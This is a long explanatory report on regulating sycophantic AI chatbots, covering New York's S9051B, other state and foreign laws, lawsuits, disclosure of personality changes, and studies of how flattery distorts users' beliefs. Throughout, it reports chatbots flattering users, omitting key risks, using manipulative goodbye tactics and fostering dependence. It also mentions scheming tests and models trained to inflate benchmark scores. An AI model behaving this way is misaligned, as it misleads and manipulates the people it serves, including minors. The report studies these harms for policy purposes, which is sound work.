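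General-purpose models can behave in similar ways when a prompt invites it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 such prompts and used three of those models to judge all the answers. The six kinds of dark pattern it tested for appeared in 48% of conversations on average. The models tried to build a false sense of friendship in 77% of the relevant tests but were sycophantic in only 13%. Sycophancy rates ranged from 1% for Claude 3 Opus to 32% for Mistral 7B.

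The sycophancy figure is low partly because the test counted only dishonesty that reinforces a user's existing beliefs, which excludes most flattery about someone's talent. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how chatbots behave in ordinary use today. A regulator could still use the method for enforcement by running the same prompts on every company's product and comparing the results.

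### New York's list of unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on October 28, 2026. The bill text in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) sets an effective date of January 1, 2027. An approval memo listed with the bill may change that date, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

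The law forbids companies to offer "unsafe AI companion features" to anyone under 18. It lists twelve categories, and four of them matter most for flattery. A chatbot may not:

- "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user";
- present anything as its own personal opinion or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks it to;
- use personal or health information that the user gave it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session;
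- optimise engagement in a way that overrides its safety guardrails.

The other eight concern pretending to be human, claiming a relationship with the user, bringing up the user's emotions unprompted, deceiving minors about being a machine, encouraging secrecy or isolation, promoting self-harm or drug abuse, sexual content, and any other features the attorney general may add by regulation.

Some of the goodbye tactics would clearly be illegal, such as a companion saying it exists only for the user, which is an emotional appeal. But the list might not cover the tactic that kept people longest, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," because it contains no flattery and no obvious emotion. The engagement rule may not cover it either, since the chatbot hasn't overridden a safety guardrail.

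The law's definition covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses," although its title refers to companions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude seem to fit. The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts customer-service bots and tools for research, efficiency or technical help, provided they can't respond on other topics. A tutor that will discuss anything is therefore not exempt just because a student uses it for homework. Bot Mutiny points out that no court or regulator has yet confirmed this reading of the text.

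Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, any profits from the violation, and an order to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law does not define "violation", so if a chatbot flatters 1,000 children, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 for one unsafe design or $25 million for 1,000 unsafe replies.

### Encouragement or flattery?

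Suppose a 15-year-old pastes in a short story and asks whether it is good enough for a school competition.

An encouraging reply might be: "The scene where Maya hides the letter is tense, and the dialogue sounds like real teenagers. The ending is rushed, though. Give it another page and then enter it."

A flattering reply might be: "This is brilliant. You're a born writer, and the judges are going to love it."

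The first reply gives specific reasons and mentions a fault, but its praise for the dialogue is still flattery if the dialogue is wooden. If the story is brilliant, the second reply's first sentence is accurate. An enforcer would have to read the story to know which reply broke the law, and two enforcers might disagree about the story. The survey by Ye and colleagues showed that specialists in sycophancy also disagree about many individual cases.

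New York's chatbot law doesn't define "flattery" or "sycophancy." The January draft, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), would have banned only replies that put flattery ahead of the user's safety. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the final version dropped this condition, and asks whether "That's a smart question" could now be illegal. Restoring the condition would keep that remark legal, but it would also let chatbots praise a weak story, since doing so endangers nobody.

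A cautious company facing a possible $25,000 penalty might remove praise altogether. The student would then get a list of faults, which may be no better for her than flattery.

The ban on opinions could also make chatbots less candid. "I think the ending is rushed" is useful criticism, but it is framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. A company can fix this by training the chatbot to say "The ending is rushed." The rule on personal information is harder to work around. If a 17-year-old told the chatbot last week that she had no savings and now asks about leaving her job, it couldn't use that fact to warn her unless she repeated it. But OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, so restricting memory may also reduce flattery.

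The attorney general can write regulations and could define flattery by how an assistant behaves across many conversations. Her office could give the assistant 100 good stories and 100 weak ones, all supposedly by 15-year-olds. If it called 90 of each brilliant, its praise wouldn't depend on the work. If it called 40 of the good stories and 5 of the weak ones brilliant, most of its praise would be earned. Companies could run the same test before a launch, and no one would have to decide whether a single compliment was excessive.

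That test would miss omissions. A chatbot that left the rent out of its advice would produce no flattering words, and it is unclear whether an omission can be an "output" that engages in sycophancy.

### What other states forbid

Twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, a comparison by three lawyers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The count includes New York because of an older law, since Hochul had not yet signed S9051B.

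All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. They differ more on manipulation and engagement.

| State | What companies must do about manipulation of minors |
|---|---|
| California, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Washington | Generally, take reasonable measures against emotional manipulation, dependence and features that maximise engagement; details vary |
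| Connecticut | Not offer minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in any of a list of harmful interactions |
| New York (older law), Rhode Island | No additional duties for minors |

"Reasonable measures" is a standard of effort, so a company that tests its chatbot and fixes the problems it finds could comply even if some manipulative replies get through. Connecticut's standard concerns what the chatbot is capable of, which is much stricter because a determined user can get most models to misbehave. Tobey and colleagues give two examples of what the laws target: offering points or rewards for continued use, and discouraging children from seeking help from adults. Neither involves flattery, though a state could argue that constant praise also creates dependence.

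The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska apply to any bot that simulates human conversation, which seems to include general assistants. Most of the others apply only to chatbots that have human-like traits and maintain a relationship over several conversations.

California added another law in September 2026. It requires companies to work out how their chatbots could harm children, explain what they did to prevent it and let an independent auditor check their compliance, according to Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

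California's approach may work better against flattery than New York's. An auditor who can see how a company trains and tests its chatbot could find that the company rewards the model for keeping children talking, which nobody can prove from a single compliment. But if the questions auditors must ask focus on self-harm and sexual content, a company could pass even if its chatbot tells every child that their story is brilliant.

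### Europe and China

The European Union's rules protect adults as well as children. Article 5 of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Kran and colleagues summarise it as a ban on techniques that push people into unwanted behaviour or impair their free choice, but the article also has a demanding requirement of harm. In the candle seller's case, a regulator would have to show that:

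1. the assistant used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision;
3. she made a decision she would not otherwise have made;
4. the decision caused her significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

Three months of unpaid rent might count as significant harm. The first condition would be harder to meet if the flattery arose by accident, as OpenAI says it did in April 2025. A company that flattered people deliberately would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

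Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans deceptive and manipulative interfaces, whether or not they cause significant harm. But it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, which make users' content available to the public, so a private conversation with an assistant probably falls outside it. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, meant to deal with dark patterns and addictive design more broadly, and planned to propose it in late 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to approve it, so it doesn't yet bind any company.

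In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft barred companies from manipulating users' emotions or making dependence a design goal. It also told them not to obstruct users who wanted to leave, which directly addresses the goodbye tactics. Inspectors could check that rule much more easily than a ban on flattery, because they would only have to say goodbye and see how the chatbot responded.

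### Suing under consumer law

State attorneys general can also use general consumer law, which prohibits deceptive business practices and protects customers of any age. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Eight more followed on October 14, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), these eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, then abused this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks.

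Arizona emphasizes what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety, as shown by the title of its Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. The eight states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI has reason to take such suits seriously. Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Fortune, 2026).

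A deception claim depends on whether a company's statements match what it knows. Suppose a company advertises its assistant as candid, but its own tests show that the assistant endorses 60 out of 100 reckless plans. An attorney general could challenge the advertisement without proving that a particular reply caused any user's losses. It is harder to bring such a claim against a company that makes no promises about candour.

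Many consumer laws also prohibit unfair practices. Under the federal test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. People can ignore a compliment, but they can't easily avoid the effects of not being told a fact. Unfairness claims therefore suit omissions better than praise, and the reverse is true of New York's ban.

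OpenAI responds that it has built age-specific protections that many rivals lack, and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company." This argument serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it is a fair point about competition. A settlement would bind only OpenAI, while New York's law applies to every chatbot company that serves users in the state.

### Adults, age checks and free speech

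New York's law will also affect adults, because a company may offer the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't a minor. It can't accept a user's word that she is an adult, though it can accept her word that she is a child. Companies must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them. They must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires them to keep it.

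The consultant Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, observes that every user gets the child's version until the company has established that she is an adult. In theory, this removes the reward for flattering unverified users, because no rival can legally do it either. But the child's version also has no opinions and can't draw on earlier personal conversations, so many adults will want to unlock the full one. Companies would then compete for verified adults as before, and might advertise a warmer personality as a reason to verify.

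The candle seller, if she is over 18, could therefore still get the sycophantic reply after proving her age. This is odd, because the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues and the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues measured the reactions of adults, whom the law doesn't protect.

Regulators still have good reasons to start with children. Popular AI cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and just over half used one at least a few times a month. Children have less experience to judge praise by, and the objection that regulation is paternalistic is weaker when the users are 13. For adults, the minimum standard of honesty described earlier would be easier to defend than a ban on compliments.

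The law is also open to challenge under the First Amendment, because bans on flattery and opinions depend on what the chatbot says. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred the sale of violent video games to minors. In 2025, it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but it relied on the long-standing rule that states may keep sexual material from children, and there is no comparable rule for praise. New York would probably argue that it is regulating product design, and the law's text does refer to "design features." That argument is more convincing for memory or simulated relationships than for telling a student that her story is good.

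Vagueness strengthens the challenge, since a company that can't tell what is illegal may suppress lawful speech to be safe. Gluck told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." In May, *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), from the Business Council, a New York business lobby, objected more broadly that an earlier version of the bill would in effect shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools. That seems exaggerated, because a company can keep serving minors if it removes the listed features. But it would be fair if companies found it cheaper to exclude minors than to remove all flattery.

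### Who shaped the New York bill?

New York State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed her bill to protect minors from AI chatbots with the attorney general's office and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Assembly passed it unanimously. Its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said it had faced significant opposition from technology and business groups, although critics sometimes suspect that the industry writes chatbot laws.

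The bill did change between January and October, though not always in the companies' favour.

| | January draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery of minors | Banned if put above the user's safety | Banned without that condition |
| Who can sue | Injured users and the attorney general | The attorney general only |
| Self-harm after a chatbot encouraged it | Courts presume the chatbot contributed, unless the company shows otherwise | No such presumption |
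| Chatbots calling themselves "I" | Banned | Not mentioned |

Removing private lawsuits was a major gain for the companies. The January draft would have let injured users seek punitive damages, and its presumption about self-harm would have helped families prove what caused the injury, the hardest part of their case. The documents don't show who asked for these changes. If companies did, they failed to soften the flattery clause, which became stricter in a later version and stayed that way.

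The law may still give large companies an advantage over small ones. Suppose age checks and legal review cost $2 million a year. That is 2 cents per user for a service with 100 million users, but $20 per user for one with 100,000. A small company would face the same costs whether it offered an unusually candid assistant or a flattering companion, and it might avoid New York in either case.

Companies can next try to influence the attorney general's regulations. They will have a strong interest in how her office defines flattery and counts violations, and such rules usually attract less public attention than bills do.

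## Would telling users about personality changes help?

The laws described so far restrict what a chatbot may do. A milder remedy would let companies change an assistant's personality but require them to tell users when they do. Suppose that in March the candle seller's assistant warned her against quitting her job, and in May it encourages her to quit. Without notice of changes, she can't tell whether her prospects have improved, she described them differently, or the company rewrote the system prompt. She also can't rely on a review from March to compare products, because the assistant may have changed since then.

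### What OpenAI promised and what it publishes

In May 2025, after withdrawing its sycophantic GPT‑4o update, OpenAI admitted to "communication errors." It had not announced the update proactively because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and its release notes had too little detail about them. It promised to announce future changes to ChatGPT's models, subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations.

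The original notice, still in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, mentions "subtle changes to the way it responds" that made GPT‑4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes." Users could not have guessed from this that the model would encourage people to act on impulse. OpenAI was more candid in a notice from August 2024, where it wrote that it would like to tell users exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem.

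OpenAI now announces changes of tone more often. Its notices for the first half of 2026 include these:

| Date | What OpenAI said about the assistant's manner |
|---|---|
| January 22 | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
| February 10 | More measured and grounded |
| March 3 | Fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends |
| March 16 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
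| May 28 | More natural in everyday conversation, with fewer overly long responses |

The January notice concerned a new system prompt, which a company could easily change without telling anyone. The second March notice is the most useful because it quotes the phrases OpenAI wanted to reduce, which resemble the hints that kept people talking to companion chatbots after they said goodbye. But none of the five notices reports how sycophantic the model was before and after the change, or mentions any drawback. "Fewer unnecessary caveats" could mean that the assistant has stopped lecturing people, or that it has stopped raising practical concerns such as the rent.

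When OpenAI made GPT‑5 warmer in August 2025, it said the model would use phrases like "good question" more often and that internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Users need this kind of statement, but outsiders can't check it without the test and the figures. The change has no entry in the *Model Release Notes*.

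Notice sometimes comes late, as it did on February 4, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that it had reduced the time one model spent thinking before it answered. It had made the first cut on January 10, partly by mistake, so for 25 days some paying users got less thinking than they had selected. This was not a personality change, but a user who noticed worse advice would have been just as puzzled as by one.

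A new model can change an assistant much more than a new prompt does. When GPT‑6 reached ordinary ChatGPT conversations in October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* described interactive visuals and answers that begin sooner, but did not cover whether GPT‑6 was warmer or more likely to disagree than the model it replaced.

Anthropic has disclosed more about personality changes in new models. The system card for Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less warm as well as less sycophantic, though few ordinary users will look for this in a long technical document.

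### What a useful notice would contain

A notice should let someone who never reads technical documents work out whether the advice she gets has changed. Here is a sample from an invented company:

> On March 3, we changed your assistant to be warmer and to give fewer warnings when you ask for personal advice. We did this because many of you found the old version cold, and the new one got more thumbs-up ratings in our trial. We also described the same 1,000 risky plans to both versions. The old version left out the main risk in 90 answers and praised 300 of the plans, while the new one left out the main risk in 160 and praised 310. When we disputed 1,000 correct answers without giving a reason, each version backed down 80 times. You can keep the old version until June 3 by choosing "February" under Settings. It costs nothing extra, and your memories will work with both versions.

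The notice gives three figures because a single sycophancy score could hide the problem. Praise has barely risen and the assistant backs down no more often than before, but it omits the main risk in 16% of answers, up from 9%. The company has to use the same test each time, or the figures won't be comparable.

Few companies would want to publish this notice, and one reason to require it is that an executive who has to sign off on the figure of 160 might decide to fix the model first. But the company might train the model to pass those 1,000 questions, so an outsider should hold some of them back. People would also stop reading the notices if every small adjustment produced one. A company could log every change on a public page and alert users only when a measured rate moved by more than a set amount, such as three percentage points.

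### Keeping the old version

If the old version remains available, the candle seller can ask both versions about her plan and compare the answers. She can also refuse a change she dislikes without giving up her saved memories.

OpenAI already gives users notice before removing a model from ChatGPT, but the amount varies. It gave 90 days' notice for o3 and 30 days' for GPT‑4.5, both of which were available only to paying users. It gave 15 days' notice for GPT‑4o, which people had already protested losing, and removed it in February 2026. Developers kept their access to GPT‑4o when ChatGPT users lost it. According to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*, anger among people who wanted GPT‑4o back later contributed to a campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions.

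Letting users keep an old version can fail to protect them, as GPT‑4o also shows, because the old version may be the more flattering one. The users most attached to it may be the ones it serves worst. A company also shouldn't keep offering a version it has withdrawn as harmful, such as the April 2025 update. A sensible rule would guarantee a transition period for ordinary style changes but let the company end it early if it published evidence of harm. The period would also need a limit because running old models costs money.

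### Does any law require notice?

No American law appears to require companies to announce changes to an assistant's personality. The disclosures that state chatbot laws require are mostly about what a chatbot is, not how it has changed. California's SB 243 also requires companies to publish their procedures for handling talk of suicide, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

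State attorneys general have asked AI companies to disclose more. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). In the letter, the Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to commit to publishing safety test results, including tests for sycophancy, before each rollout. They also asked them to notify users who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic answers, publish the changes made in response, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy. These requests are not legally binding, although the attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards may be breaking existing laws. They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, but the tone notices that OpenAI published after that date still included no sycophancy figures.

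European consumers may already have a right to notice under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which covers digital services supplied over a period of time. If a company changes a service beyond what is needed to keep it as the contract promised, it must inform the consumer clearly. If the change harms her use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably far in advance. She can then cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified service at no extra cost.

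The directive predates ChatGPT and does not mention AI, so whether it covers personality changes is open to interpretation. A subscriber whose assistant turned cold could argue that her use of it had suffered, but one who was delighted by a more flattering assistant would have no reason to complain. The directive also doesn't require companies to disclose sycophancy figures. The European Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act, with nearly twenty new obligations, on November 11, 2026, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states could add a clearer rule as they negotiate the act.

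### Can a perfect reasoner resist a flatterer?

Notice is useful only if people can do something with it. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this on simulated users who reason perfectly. Each user wonders which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts out 50% sure of each. A conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

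1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and will make something up if necessary.
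4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The researchers varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement.

A user who assumes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds that the falsehood is true by 1.5 (60/40) after each misleading fact and divides them by 1.5 after each accurate one. She therefore reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones. This happens to fewer than 1% of users with an impartial chatbot, but to half of users with one that is always sycophantic, because it reinforces whichever opinion they state first. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds caused significantly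 more of these spirals than an impartial one.

Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true statements. This helped, but spirals still became more common as sycophancy increased, because the chatbot could choose which truths to report. The model's settings show how this works when the chatbot is always sycophantic. If the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If she states the true opinion, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only when both facts are misleading, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). The share of misleading facts she hears therefore depends on what she already believes:

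| Her confidence in the truth | Misleading facts from an impartial chatbot | Misleading facts from a truthful flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 40% | 59% |

At the start, the flattering chatbot misleads her no more often than the impartial one. But if a few unlucky facts make her doubt the truth, most of what she hears next will deepen that doubt. If the conversation had no time limit, about 15% of the flattering chatbot's users would spiral, compared with 0.8% of the impartial chatbot's users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found a similar problem in real people, using the number puzzle described earlier.

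The second remedy was to warn users how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. They still didn't know how often theirs was sycophantic, so they estimated that during the conversation. Warned users spiralled much less often, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of rounds, their risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial one. Above 50%, they could spot the flattery quickly and discount it. Combining the remedies did not eliminate the risk either. Warned users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that flattered them with selected facts than to one that made things up, probably because selective facts leave fewer signs of bias.

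A warned user still faces some risk, but it is small. If she starts out 50% sure of a false claim and understands the chatbot's methods, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of it is at most about 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the remaining increases in risk can be small, but point out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Their simulated users also have no other source of information, whereas a real person can ask a friend or a rival assistant. But real people reason less well than the simulated users, and two men whose delusions were widely reported kept spiralling even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

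### Warnings tested on people

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel. The chatbot had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and it had no detectable effect. A second added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." A third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

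The table compares the two stronger labels with no label, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18* | −0.16* |
| Inclination to use it again | −0.15* | −0.11* |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 | −0.01 |

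The warning labels made people trust the chatbot a little less but did not reliably change what they thought about their quarrel. A modest benefit is still possible, since the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the warnings failed because people still felt just as understood by the chatbot, or because they assumed the warning applied to others.

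The labels may affect competition more than they affect the quarrels. People were less inclined to return to a chatbot labelled as sycophantic, so if only the more flattering assistants had to carry the label, their makers could lose customers. The attorneys general asked for a permanent on-screen warning on every product, which would give no company an advantage for being candid.

### Figures for journalists, buyers and regulators

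A warning relies on the user to correct for flattery while she is being flattered. Published measurements can help her even if she never reads them, because other people can act on them. A journalist could report that an assistant now omits the main risk in 16% of answers. An employer choosing an assistant for 10,000 staff could refuse to buy one that omits it in more than 10% of answers. An attorney general could compare the figure with the company's advertising, which would make a deception claim much easier to bring.

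These readers can detect omissions that the candle seller can't. She sees one answer to one question, and nothing in it shows that a fact is missing. Someone who sees the results of 1,000 questions can spot the omissions without knowing anything about her life. The figures would also help with the problem in the earlier hotel example, where a company gains little by exposing a rival's hidden charges. A journalist or regulator can use the figures without needing to win the rival's customers.

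Published figures would help less with companion chatbots, because few companies buy them and their users may want the flattery. The figures would also be less convincing if each company did its own testing, so the attorneys general asked for independent audits and for outside researchers to be free to publish without company approval. Even accurate figures would be hard to compare if one company tested its assistant on risky business plans and another on family quarrels.

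## Could companies agree on shared limits to flattery?

Companies could make their sycophancy figures comparable by agreeing on one test. They could also agree on a limit, such as how often an assistant may leave out the main risk of a plan. In the earlier example with two companies and 100 users, a company that gives up flattery alone loses users, but if both give it up, each keeps its 50. A shared limit could therefore help users without hurting the companies. But each company would be tempted to cheat, and the agreement might break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors.

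### Why would a company keep its promise?

Suppose the two companies promise each other to stay candid. Competitors can often enforce such a promise by threatening to retaliate, but here the threat wouldn't deter cheating. A company that breaks the promise has 70 users until its rival notices. Once the rival starts flattering too, each has 50, so the company that broke the promise is no worse off than if it had kept it.

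Retaliation works better if flattery also brings complaints and bad press that hurt a company as much as losing five users a month. A company that cheats then gains the equivalent of 15 users a month while its rival stays candid, but loses the equivalent of five a month once both flatter. If the cheating goes unnoticed for one month, the rival has to retaliate for three months to cancel the gain. If the companies test each other's assistants only every three months, cancelling the gain could take nine months.

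Outsiders can penalize cheating. Suppose large employers refuse to buy from any company whose assistant fails a public test for flattery, and the lost sales hurt a company as much as losing 25 users. If its rival is candid, a company then has 50 users by staying candid and the equivalent of 45 by flattering. If its rival flatters, it has 30 by staying candid and the equivalent of 25 by flattering. Each company does better by being candid whatever the other does, so neither needs a promise from its rival.

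Employers have little such power over companion chatbots. A company could also sell employers a candid assistant and give everyone else a flattering one, unless employers asked to see results for the consumer version too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks job candidates can put similar pressure on companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. This account makes his company look good, and candidates may care less about sycophancy than about catastrophic risks.

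Appeals without such pressure have a poor record. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. No company stopped, and he thinks this was because none could trust the others to follow. Limiting flattery would demand much less of companies than a pause. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked extra flattery, so a company might lose nothing by limiting it on everyday decisions. Companies would be more tempted to exceed the limits in relationship advice, so a shared test would have to cover it.

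### What OpenAI and Anthropic already promise

The two companies' published rules are similar. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. In October 2025, it added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

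Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. It also wants Claude to avoid deliberately vague answers. That comes fairly close to covering the sycophantic reply to the candle seller, which left out the rent.

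So the companies agree on the principle, but each decides for itself what a user's "best" or "genuine" interest is. Neither document sets a limit that an outsider could measure, such as a maximum share of answers that omit the main risk.

A published rule also does little if nobody tests whether models follow it. When OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update that broke its rule against sycophancy, the rule was two months old and OpenAI still had no launch test for it.

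Anthropic has since used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in 37,657 real conversations in which people asked its model, Claude, for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the classifier found it in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering figures. But it chose the criteria, which were whether Claude pushed back, held its position, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, and none of these directly covers leaving out a fact.

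Outside checks are becoming more common for other risks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they can verify whether it keeps its safety commitments. These evaluators could also look for rewards for engagement. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank.

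Competing AI companies are willing to sign a shared agreement, at least when it binds them only loosely. In September 2026, six of them signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves."

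### When two rivals tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Anthropic, whose tests covered sycophancy, found that every model in the exercise except OpenAI's o3 was sycophantic to some degree, including its own Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The result fits Goedecke's impression that o3 flattered people less than GPT‑4o did.

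According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI in return tested whether Claude follows instructions in the right order of priority, resists attempts to get around its safeguards, makes things up, or schemes. Sycophancy was not on the list, so only Anthropic tested for it.

OpenAI (2025) warns against reading the results as a ranking. Each company knew its own models better, both switched off some safeguards for the tests, and the scenarios were deliberately difficult. The models were also already on sale, so the exercise could not have stopped a bad launch. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models for fear of regulators.

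Still, the exercise shows that rivals can cooperate even when relations are bad. According to Engadget, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in the month they published the results, over an alleged breach of its terms of service. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and wrote that more standardisation would make the next round easier. It saw a particular role in this for independent evaluators, such as the American and British governments' AI institutes.

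Companies no longer need each other's permission for much of this, because some test tools are public. Anthropic has released Petri, which anyone can use to audit and compare models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is more targeted. A researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool generates scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour occurs. The paper compares 16 models on four behaviours. A consumer group could describe "encourages a risky plan without mentioning the main risk" and run the same test on every major assistant.

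Someone still has to choose the test, and existing sycophancy tests can place the same model at opposite ends of their rankings. A fixed public test is also easy to train for. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods that improved models' scores on several public safety benchmarks at once, while largely preserving the models' general abilities. This helps users only if the benchmarks measure what models leave out as well as how much they compliment.

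### The lawsuit over slowing down

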